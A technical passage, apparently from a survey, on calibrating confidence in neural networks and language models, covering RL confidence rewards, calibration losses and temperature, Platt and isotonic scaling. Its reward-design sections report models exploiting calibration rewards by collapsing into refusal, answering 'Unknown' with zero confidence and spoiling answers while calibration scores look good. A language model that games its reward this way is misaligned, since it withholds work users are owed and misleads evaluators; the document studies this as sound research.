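Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with each reward. They also used a modified HotpotQA, in which they called a question easy if both relevant paragraphs were present, medium if one was missing, and hard if both were missing. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy after training. The hybrid reward in the last row is $c$ for a right answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

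| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.424 |
| Brier term alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Log term alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Correctness with log term | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Correctness with doubled Brier term | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
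| Correctness with small log term | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.433 |
| RLCR | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.406 |
| Hybrid | 0.611 | 0.400 | 0.192 | 0.264 |

Both pure calibration rewards substantially reduced accuracy, in close agreement with the theory. The doubled Brier term reduced it by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The log term, which has a higher threshold for giving up, reduced it more at every difficulty level. Some of the models trained with these rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

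A larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same selectivity. After training with the log term, its refusal rate rose from 27% to 66% on the hard questions and from 1% to 7% on the easy ones, as judged by another language model.

Calibration measures do not reveal this behavior. On HotpotQA-Modified as a whole, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the log term had an ECE of 0.024 and an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.064 and 0.747 for RLCR. But its accuracy was only 0.095, compared with 0.417 for RLCR. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well because it gave almost no confidence to the answers it had spoiled. It is therefore best to check accuracy first when comparing confidence rewards.

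Training does not always lead models to exploit the loophole. On BigMath, a broader set of mathematics problems, accuracy reached 0.671 with the doubled Brier term and 0.674 with a correctness-only reward, even though it started at only 0.25. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that a log term lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA accuracy only from 62.1% to 59.5%. But on an artificial task in which the same model had to predict which of five outcomes would come next after seeing at most five draws, training with the log term made it give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy on that task, with an ECE of 0.02.

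Training with the hybrid reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath by more than a third, even though the reward meets all the conditions. The conditions guarantee only that better answers never receive a lower reward, and the gain in reward may be small. At $p=0.2$, the hybrid reward rises with $p$ at a rate of $-\ln(1-0.2)\approx0.22$, compared with 0.4 for RLCR and 1 for correctness alone. This weak incentive on hard questions is a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, although Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

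### Averaging abstention rewards

Abstention rewards can also produce honest confidence. Under Chow's rule, if a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, answering pays only when $p$ is above $t$. Now suppose that the model states $c$ before anyone chooses the threshold, and that its answer counts only at thresholds below $c$. With a weight of $w(t)$ on each threshold, the total rewards for right and wrong answers are

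$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

A model that states $c=p$ answers at exactly the thresholds where answering raises its expected reward. No other stated confidence earns more on average, and every other one earns less if every threshold has some weight. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, because both rewards start at 0.

Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives the RLCR reward, which is $1-(1-c)^2$ for right answers and $-c^2$ for wrong ones. Weighting every threshold equally gives the hybrid reward, which is $c$ for right answers and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones. Tan and colleagues credit the averaging method to Wu and colleagues and prove a converse, that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

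Xuan and colleagues had proposed such a gap between the fixed amounts for right and wrong answers when training agents that use tools. With the gap, a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one even when both are given with zero confidence. The gap also strengthens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Adding 0.5 to RLCR's reward for every right answer raises the rate at which expected reward increases with $p$ from $2p$ to $0.5+2p$, and leaves the optimal confidence unchanged.

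Che and colleagues also use stated confidence to remedy collapse into refusal. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and software can then withhold any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. Because the model no longer samples refusal as an action, one of the three conditions for the collapse is missing. The user can also change the threshold without retraining. The reward must still give no advantage to deliberate errors, because a wrong answer with zero confidence amounts to a refusal.

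### Rewards ordered by bias

The weights on the thresholds also determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence costs more. If the model states a confidence $c$ above $p$, it answers at thresholds between $p$ and $c$ where it should have declined. If $c$ is below $p$, it declines where it should have answered. In both cases the loss is

$$\int_p^c v(t)\,(t-p)\,dt,\qquad v(t)=\frac{w(t)}{1-t}.$$

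For RLCR, $v$ is constant, and the loss is $(c-p)^2$ for both overconfidence and underconfidence. If $v$ rises with $t$, overconfidence increases the loss more than an equal amount of underconfidence does, and if $v$ falls, it increases the loss less. The optimum is $c=p$ in every case, so the difference matters only when a model's stated confidence is not equal to $p$.

Tan and colleagues built a series of such rewards, from one for correctness alone, which does not penalize overconfidence, to the hybrid reward. They measured calibration bias after training, with negative values indicating overconfidence. The first three result columns are for Qwen2.5-3B and the last is for Qwen3-4B.

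| Weight $v(t)$, up to a constant | BigMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA-Modified, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correctness only) | −0.317 | −0.335 | −0.547 | −0.377 |
| $1/(1+1000t)$ | −0.183 | −0.331 | −0.229 | −0.333 |
| $1/(1+4t)$ | −0.038 | −0.132 | −0.013 | −0.210 |
| $1/(1+t)$ | −0.015 | −0.156 | −0.115 | −0.140 |
| 1 (RLCR) | −0.024 | −0.123 | −0.061 | −0.152 |
| $1/(1+(1-t))$ | −0.019 | −0.118 | −0.078 | −0.140 |
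| $1/(1+4(1-t))$ | +0.042 | −0.109 | −0.057 | −0.163 |
| $1/(1-t)$ (hybrid) | −0.005 | −0.108 | −0.046 | −0.177 |

Overconfidence generally falls down the table, though not at every step. Most of the change occurs in the first three rows, and all but one of the models remained overconfident. In the larger model, the last two rewards left slightly more overconfidence than RLCR did, even though they penalize overconfidence more heavily.

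### A sampled Brier reward for classifiers

A classifier with a fixed list of options can learn from a similar reward without writing a number, because it already assigns a probability $\pi_k$ to each option $k$. Training samples an option and gives it a reward of $y_k-\pi_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the policy gradient treats this reward as a constant, the average update is

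$$\sum_k\pi_k\,(y_k-\pi_k)\,\nabla\ln\pi_k=\sum_k(y_k-\pi_k)\,\nabla\pi_k=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_k(\pi_k-y_k)^2.$$

Each sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate of half the negative gradient of the Brier score over all classes. Subtracting the option's own probability is enough to change a reward that favors full confidence into one that favors the true probabilities.

Training must treat the reward as a constant when differentiating. If it also differentiated the reward with respect to $\pi_k$, the optimal confidence in an option with true probability $p_k$ would be $p_k/2+1/(2K)$, where $K$ is the number of options. With two options, a true probability of 0.9 would give a confidence of only 0.7.

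When the right label is known, training directly on the Brier score gives the same average update as sampling an option, with less variance. For example, if a two-class model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the exact update to the logit margin is 0.018. With sampling, the update is 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.09 otherwise. The standard deviation is 0.024, which is larger than the mean. Sampling is useful only if a checker can grade the sampled option without revealing the right one.

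### Separate updates for the answer and the confidence

Training can also prevent deliberate errors by not applying the calibration reward to the answer. Rewarding Doubt, a method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, rewards stated confidence with a clipped log score and has no separate reward for correctness. Earlier work on the method found that applying this reward only to the text about confidence can preserve accuracy.

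*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested the idea with a Brier reward, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell to zero when the reward applied to the whole response. Applying it only to the analysis and the confidence gave an accuracy of 62.0% and an ECE of 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so the confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, possibly because correctness training had already narrowed the range of the model's outputs.

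Ma and colleagues train both parts at once in a method called DCPO. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and the answer, and a confidence reward updates only the stated confidence. They justify the separation by proving that, in an overconfident model, the update direction that improves accuracy worsens calibration. Correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so making them more probable raises the mean confidence.

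However, the proof holds accuracy fixed in the calibration loss, and its conclusion reverses if accuracy can also rise. In the same calculation, accuracy $a$ rises at a rate of $a(1-a)$. Mean confidence rises at that rate times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong responses, which cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence shrinks or stays the same. The case for separate updates therefore depends on the experiments.

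DCPO rewards a confidence $c$ with $-|c-T|$, where the target $T$ is a weighted average of the answer's correctness and the share of right answers in its group. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, 60% of the group's answers are right, and the model cannot tell which. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The expected reward is highest when the model's confidence is 0.8, the median target, whereas with a squared difference it would be highest at the mean, 0.6.

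Even so, DCPO did well in tests on Qwen3-8B. Over five sets of mathematics problems, it had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR and 57.4% and 0.372 for a GRPO model that stated its confidence. When Ma and colleagues merged DCPO's two updates, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. Using only the group's accuracy as the target raised the ECE to 0.209, and using only the answer's own correctness lowered accuracy to 58.7%.

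RLCR lost accuracy only on the hardest problems, although Ma and colleagues conclude that it trades accuracy for calibration. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, RLCR was 7.2 and 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the GRPO model that stated its confidence, but it was more accurate on the three easier sets. This pattern is consistent with RLCR's weaker incentive to improve where accuracy is below one half. Chance may also have contributed, because the AIME sets are small.

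On two sets of recent programming problems, RLCR solved 26.7% and 24.8%. GRPO solved 32.0% and 27.8%, and DCPO solved 31.4% and 28.3%. Accuracy was below 50% on both sets, so these results fit the same explanation.

### Clustering on a few values

A reward can reinforce only the confidence values that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three current open models. Each model almost always stated one of a few high values. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also had high confidence.

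Reinforcement learning has difficulty breaking up such clusters because, as with answers, the policy gradient gives only a small push toward a value that the model rarely states, even if that value would earn more reward. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right and states either 0.95 or 0.30. If it states 0.30 half of the time, the push toward that value is 0.106. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the push is 0.004, and a group of eight responses has only an 8% chance of including that value. The same effect makes it hard for a model that has almost stopped answering to start again.

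When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Throughout training, the model stated few different confidence values per question. Training mostly changed how likely it was to state each of its usual values, which can correct the average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Models trained with other confidence rewards also clustered their stated confidence around a few values.

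This differs from the wide spread reported for RLCR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, but that result came from a different starting model, one with no earlier reinforcement learning. When the same research team trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, the ECE was still 0.23 with RLCR, compared with 0.36 with a correctness-only reward, and RLCR's AUROC was 0.58. The division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues describe it as part of the usual training method.

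Tan and colleagues' results on BigMath show that a model's overall bias can be small even when its confidence spread is narrow. After RLCR training, Qwen2.5-3B had a bias of only −0.024 on the whole test set.

| BigMath questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.953 | 0.861 | +0.092 |
| Medium | 0.748 | 0.716 | +0.032 |
| Hard | 0.312 | 0.505 | −0.193 |

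Accuracy differed by 0.64 between easy and hard questions, but mean confidence differed by only 0.36. The model was underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning, to widen the range of stated confidences. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 80% of the responses to a question are right, the right ones get 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.4, which still average 0.8. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learns the confidence from all the selected responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it does not learn to imitate mistakes.

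On 16 benchmarks, CalibSFT lowered calibration error and improved the ranking of answers when used with each of five confidence-training methods, including RLCR, DCPO and Rewarding Doubt. Accuracy stayed about the same. Confidence after reinforcement learning was also less clustered and followed task difficulty more closely.

An earlier experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* also showed that supervised training before RLCR can help. The model first learned from 500 written analyses of uncertainty that contained no confidence values. On mathematics problems, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered the ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. But accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mainly because the model often reached the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

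## Correcting confidence: calibration terms in the loss and adjustment after training

Developers can correct a network's confidence by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes miscalibration directly. They can also leave training unchanged and pass the trained network's outputs through a simple function fitted on held-out data. Adjustment after training takes less compute, and in most comparisons it works about as well.

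### Making calibration error differentiable

Binned ECE is a poor training loss because each answer belongs entirely to one bin. A tiny change in confidence usually leaves every answer in its bin, so each bin's accuracy stays fixed. When a confidence crosses a boundary, the ECE jumps and has no derivative. A bin's mean confidence still has a gradient, but following it only moves all the confidences in the bin up or down together and doesn't account for answers changing bins.

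Karandikar, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, let each answer belong partly to several bins. If bin $j$ has its center at $\xi_j$, an answer with confidence $c$ belongs to it to the degree

$$u_j(c)=\frac{e^{-(c-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-(c-\xi_i)^2/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how far the bins overlap. With ten bins and $\tau=0.01$, an answer with confidence 0.80 counts 44% toward each of the two nearest bins and 6% toward each of the next two. Raising the confidence to 0.81 changes the two largest shares to 48% and 39%. Every bin's accuracy and mean confidence now change smoothly, so gradient descent can lower an ECE computed from them.

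A kernel makes bins unnecessary. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed a measure of this kind, MMCE, in 2018:

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(o_i-c_i)(o_j-c_j)\,k(c_i,c_j).$$

The kernel $k$ is close to 1 when two answers have similar confidence and shrinks as the difference grows. If answers at some confidence level are wrong too often, their errors share a sign and the products add up, while chance errors mostly cancel.

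Neither measure can be the whole loss, because a model could minimize it by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy. Training therefore adds the measure to a primary loss such as cross-entropy. Karandikar and colleagues also tested soft AvUC, a term that penalizes certainty in wrong answers and uncertainty in right ones. In an older version, the penalty for a confident error shrank as the confidence grew, and soft AvUC corrects this.

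The table gives some of their results. Their ECE is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least as high as the usual ECE with the same bins.

| Dataset | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 9.10% | 5.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy with MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77% | 4.06% |
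| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.66% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss with soft bins | 78.6% | 2.30% | 5.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss with soft AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57% | 4.15% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 75.8% | 3.81% | 2.17% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy with soft bins | 74.7% | 3.11% | 1.92% |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy with soft AvUC | 75.6% | 2.26% | 2.02% |

In the best-known result from 2021, replacing plain cross-entropy with focal loss plus soft AvUC reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 by 82%, with a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. Focal loss alone cut ECE by about half. On ImageNet, cross-entropy followed by temperature scaling did as well as soft AvUC without temperature scaling.

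### Calibration terms on memorized data

Once a network has memorized its training set, a calibration term computed on that set is a poor measure of calibration on new data. The network classifies every training example correctly, so every bin has an accuracy of 1 and the term is lowest at full confidence. Minimizing the term therefore raises confidence, as minimizing cross-entropy does.

The earlier two-class model is right on all its training items and 90% of test items, so a confidence of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated on the test set but has a calibration error of 0.10 on the training set. Raising the confidence to 0.993 lowers the calibration error on the training set to 0.007 but raises it on the test set to 0.093. Karandikar and colleagues acknowledge that training with cross-entropy can reach perfect accuracy and calibration on the training set. They developed interleaved training for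 such cases, and their calibration terms still reduced test ECE when used with it.

### Socrates Loss

A more recent loss gives the network an extra output class, "unknown". Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, define the loss on one example as

$$L=-(1-p_y)^\gamma\bigl[t\log p_y+\beta(1-t)\log p_u\bigr],$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_u$ that of the unknown class. The factor in front comes from focal loss. The weight $\beta$ is the amount by which the most probable wrong class exceeds the unknown class, or zero if it does not. If the network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for unknown, $\beta$ is 0.3, and the loss favors moving probability to the unknown class.

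The target $t$ starts at 1 and then follows a running average of $p_y$. On an example that the network keeps getting wrong, $t$ falls, so the loss puts less weight on the label and more on the unknown class. This gives the network an alternative to memorizing hard examples. On an easy example, $t$ stays near 1 and the loss is almost the same as focal loss.

Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues compared it with cross-entropy before and after temperature scaling, averaging results over five runs. Accuracy under the two losses differed by less than one percentage point in every row.

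| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, cross-entropy rescaled | ECE, Socrates | ECE, Socrates rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 9.09% | 4.67% | 4.39% | 8.32% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 1.58% | 1.57% | 2.49% | 6.91% |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 7.28% | 2.26% | 0.81% | 7.34% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 13.17% | 3.03% | 3.45% | 9.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 10.17% | 2.90% | 2.86% | 7.19% |
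| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 16.42% | 1.83% | 4.10% | 10.12% |

Socrates Loss clearly beat rescaled cross-entropy on Food-101 but clearly lost to it on SVHN and with the transformer. The other three differences were under half a percentage point. The main advantage of Socrates Loss is that it needs no adjustment after training. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues argue that this matters when a developer reuses a network's weights for another task, because a correction fitted to the old outputs does not carry over.

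Temperature scaling made every Socrates network worse. The paper attributes this to the method being designed for overconfident networks, but a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so underconfidence alone should not make it fail. The extra class or the fitting procedure may be involved. In a further test with a pretrained transformer, the reported accuracy of the cross-entropy networks rose from 71.0% to 74.5% after temperature scaling. The method cannot raise accuracy, so something else must have differed between the two measurements.

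### Temperature scaling step by step

Temperature scaling needs a set of labeled examples that the network did not train on. The developer runs the network on them once, stores the logits, and looks for the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy when it divides all the logits. The search is easier in terms of $\beta=1/T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the cross-entropy is convex in $\beta$, with derivative

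$$L'(\beta)=\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl(\sum_k p_{ik}z_{ik}-z_{i,y_i}\Bigr),$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the original logit of class $k$ on example $i$, $p_{ik}$ is its probability after scaling, and $y_i$ is the true class. The derivative only rises with $\beta$, so the developer can find the point where it is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. The network then uses the same temperature for every later input.

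Suppose a two-class network's answers on held-out data fall into three equally large groups, with confidences of 0.692, 0.941 and 0.988 and accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Temperature | Confidence in the three groups | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.692, 0.941, 0.988 | 0.874 | 0.130 | 0.107 | 0.586 |
| 2 | 0.600, 0.800, 0.900 | 0.767 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.499 |
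| 4 | 0.551, 0.667, 0.750 | 0.656 | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.540 |

The best temperature is 2. It lowers the mean confidence by more than 0.1, to 0.767, which matches the accuracy, but hardly changes the overall spread. Softmax maps large margins to confidences close to 1, and a higher temperature spreads those confidences out. For the two most confident groups alone, the same temperature would raise the standard deviation from 0.023 to 0.050.

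The fit is perfect here because the three accuracies happen to lie on one temperature curve. In general, temperature scaling does not directly minimize ECE. With two classes, the derivative becomes the average of $s_i(c_i-o_i)$, where $s_i$ is the gap between the two logits, so answers with large gaps influence the temperature most. This weighting can leave the mean confidence different from the accuracy and helps explain how ECE can rise, as it did for the focal-loss networks above.

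The temperature can also be fitted to other targets. Mattei and Loureiro describe a method by Clarté and colleagues that chooses the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy. Karandikar and colleagues chose the temperature that minimizes soft-binned ECE, and this usually beat standard temperature scaling on corrupted images.

Temperature scaling fails if the network classifies every held-out example correctly. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted network becomes fully confident. A classifier with 99% accuracy has a 37% chance of getting 100 held-out examples all right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly.

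They trace the idea to a 1958 test by the statistician Cox, who interpreted the result in terms of spread. The probabilities "vary too much" if the best $\beta$ is below 1 and "do not vary enough" if it is above 1.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits a slope $u$ and an intercept $v$ to the log-odds of the confidence:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\,\ell+v)}},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

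Here $u$ and $v$ are again chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out outcomes. With two classes and $v=0$, this method is temperature scaling with $u=1/T$. The intercept $v$ corrects the bias from unequal weights described earlier.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. It sorts the held-out answers from lowest to highest confidence and gives each a first estimate of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two and uses their average, repeating this until the estimates never fall. If six sorted answers are wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right, it merges the second and third, and the new confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.

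This example also shows the danger of small samples, because three correct answers do not justify full confidence. Isotonic regression can fit calibration curves that a single temperature cannot, but it needs more labeled examples.

Matrix scaling fits a matrix and an intercept to the whole vector of logits, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues applied it to a cross-entropy network on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 58.8% and ECE rose from 13% to 41%. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear type that never changes the predicted class. They add that careful regularization can make matrix scaling competitive.

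### Rankings and ties

A correction that keeps confidences in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Platt scaling of the confidence keeps the order whenever its slope is positive, and so does temperature scaling with two classes.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. The first input has two moderately likely alternatives, which both gain probability as the temperature rises, whereas the second already had one strong alternative. According to the paper, such reversals should affect very few inputs.

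| Method | Order of confidences | Ties | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, two classes | Kept | None | Kept |
| Temperature scaling, more classes | Can change slightly | Rare | Kept |
| Platt scaling of the confidence | Kept if the slope is positive | None | Kept |
| Isotonic regression of the confidence | Never reversed | Yes | Kept |
| Histogram binning of the confidence | Can change between bins | Yes, within every bin | Kept |
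| Matrix scaling | Can change | Rare | Can change |

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so ten bins leave at most ten different values. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUROC, while isotonic regression gave the best AUROC of the methods it compared. Isotonic regression also creates ties, but it gives answers the same confidence only where the held-out outcomes contradict their order. This cannot lower AUROC on the held-out data, but it may do so on new data if the contradictions were due to chance.

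### Spread after recalibration

Nair and Sinaga claim that adjustment after training calibrates a network only by destroying the spread of its confidence. They tested three methods on a network with about 94.7% accuracy.

| Method | ECE | Mean confidence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 0.853 | 0.309 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.847 | 0.275 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.948 | 0.091 |
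| Platt scaling | 0.019 | 0.946 | 0.068 |

Much of the fall in spread was necessary for calibration. At this accuracy, the spread of an exactly calibrated confidence can be at most 0.224, or 0.154 if the network always picks the more likely of two classes. Under the lower limit, about two thirds of the reduction with Platt scaling was unavoidable.

The original values were also unusual because their standard deviation was above 0.25, the maximum possible for numbers between 0.5 and 1. They were therefore not the top probabilities of a two-class softmax, and some must have been well below 0.5. On average, the network was underconfident by 0.094. Temperature scaling barely helped because it can only move all such values toward 0.5 or all of them away from it, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression could raise them all.

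The rest of the reduction probably reflects variation in confidence that did not correspond to variation in accuracy, though some of it may come from the methods. The smooth curve of Platt scaling can flatten real differences, while isotonic regression may have kept some differences that were due to chance, as 400 validation examples would contain only about 21 errors. Nair and Sinaga report no AUROC or Brier score for this test, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributed. But Platt scaling with a positive slope loses no information, because anyone who knows its two parameters can recover the original confidences.

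They also state as a theorem that any method that achieves a low ECE must reduce the variance of confidence. Their proof contains a sign error, and rearranging its last inequality correctly gives the opposite conclusion. Their synthetic medical data also contradict the theorem, since Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.019 to 0.013 but raised the standard deviation of confidence from 0.202 to 0.212. On CIFAR-10, the widest spread was 0.163 among corrections applied after training and 0.144 among training methods.

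### Corrections under dataset shift

A fitted correction works only while the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same. If new images lower the accuracy of each group in the worked example by 0.1 but leave the logits unchanged, the rescaled network becomes overconfident by 0.1, and this cannot be detected from its outputs alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues fitted several corrections on familiar images and tested them on shifted ones. The corrections worked best under shift when the held-out set also contained texture photographs unrelated to the task, about one for every ten ordinary images. Once the researchers accounted for this addition, the choice of correction made no significant difference. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as an energy-based method designed for shift, which sets a separate temperature for each input.

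The textures probably help because the network cannot classify them correctly, which raises the fitted temperature. The resulting lower confidence suits shifted images but not familiar ones, on which ECE rose in several datasets. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to an input's distance from known data, improved calibration on some datasets and worsened it on others.

As noted earlier, label smoothing, entropy penalties and focal loss had no consistent advantage once a correction was applied, probably because they largely change the scale of the logits, which temperature scaling can do after training. Karandikar and colleagues had instead concluded that training for calibration beats cross-entropy with temperature scaling under shift, but their shifts were mostly artificial corruptions such as those in CIFAR-10-C, and the best loss differed between datasets. Roschewitz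 and colleagues used real changes of scanner, place and population, so their evidence is the better guide to practice for the common losses, though they did not test the soft calibration terms.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction was used. Correcting each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted images than correcting the average, but correcting the average gave a lower ECE on unshifted images in five of the eight datasets.

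A short argument makes sense of this. If member $m$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then

$$\max_k\frac1M\sum_m p_k^{(m)}\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_m\max_k p_k^{(m)},$$

so the confidence of the ensemble is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the answer. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. If each member is calibrated, the ensemble is therefore underconfident on familiar data, which leaves a margin for the loss of accuracy under shift. A correction fitted to the average removes that margin.

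Adding textures to the held-out set often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted images. Adding them may lower confidence too far when averaging has already lowered it. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models.

### Stopping for ranking quality, then calibrating

If a correction after training can repair calibration, training does not have to preserve it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to choosing when to stop training. It splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction, and it depends on how well the outputs separate the classes. In the Brier decomposition used earlier, it corresponds to uncertainty minus resolution.

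A network's errors in confidence and in distinguishing inputs usually reach their minimum at different times. As the network fits its training set, its confidence can become too high while its ability to distinguish inputs is still improving. Stopping at the lowest validation loss then minimizes neither error. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after each epoch, keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling, and apply the temperature correction to it. This often selects a later epoch with a higher unscaled loss.

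They trained two convolutional networks ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Stopping this way gave a lower test log loss than stopping on ordinary validation loss and then applying temperature scaling, and it was more reliable than stopping on accuracy. They also tested boosted trees and two neural networks on 196 tabular datasets. The method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results were noisier on small or easy ones. Ranjan and colleagues had reported similar gains in 2024, including for the instruction tuning of language models.

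A simple model shows why confidence can be corrected separately from the ability to distinguish classes. If two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same shape, the direction of a linear classifier's weight vector determines how well it separates them, and the vector's length determines its confidence. Temperature scaling changes only the length, and a single temperature removes all the calibration error. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an intercept.

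Hebbalaguppe and colleagues separate the two goals more fully. Their method, RefCal, first trains the features with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart. It then freezes the features and trains a classifier on them with a calibration loss. On the imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, adding the feature stage to MMCE training raised accuracy from 49.1% to 55.9% and lowered ECE from 25.9% to 7.9%.

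With mixup on ordinary CIFAR-100, however, the same procedure raised ECE from 5.5% to 27.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 74.8%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues motivate the method by saying that common calibration methods often make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results on the imbalanced data support this for label smoothing, which lowered the AUC from 94.0% to 92.1%, but not for MMCE, which raised it to 94.4%.

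### Language models after reinforcement learning

Temperature scaling can undo part of the overconfidence from a correctness-only reward. In the earlier example with a KL anchor, training raised confidences of 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.92 and 0.99996. A temperature of 4.8 brings them back to 0.62 and 0.89 and raises their standard deviation from 0.04 to 0.14. Without the anchor, both confidences would approach 1, and no temperature could separate them.

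Temperature has a less predictable effect on longer answers because it acts on each token. Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common belief that a higher temperature always makes a language model's output more varied. Suppose a response begins with token A 90% of the time, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely continuations, and otherwise begins with token B, followed by a fixed text. Doubling the temperature raises the probability of B from 10% to 25%. The response that starts with B is the most likely complete response, so the model has become more confident in it.

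More training can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* recommends a short stage of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The drop in ECE reported earlier, from 0.163 to 0.034, measures the effect of this fine-tuning, because the starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

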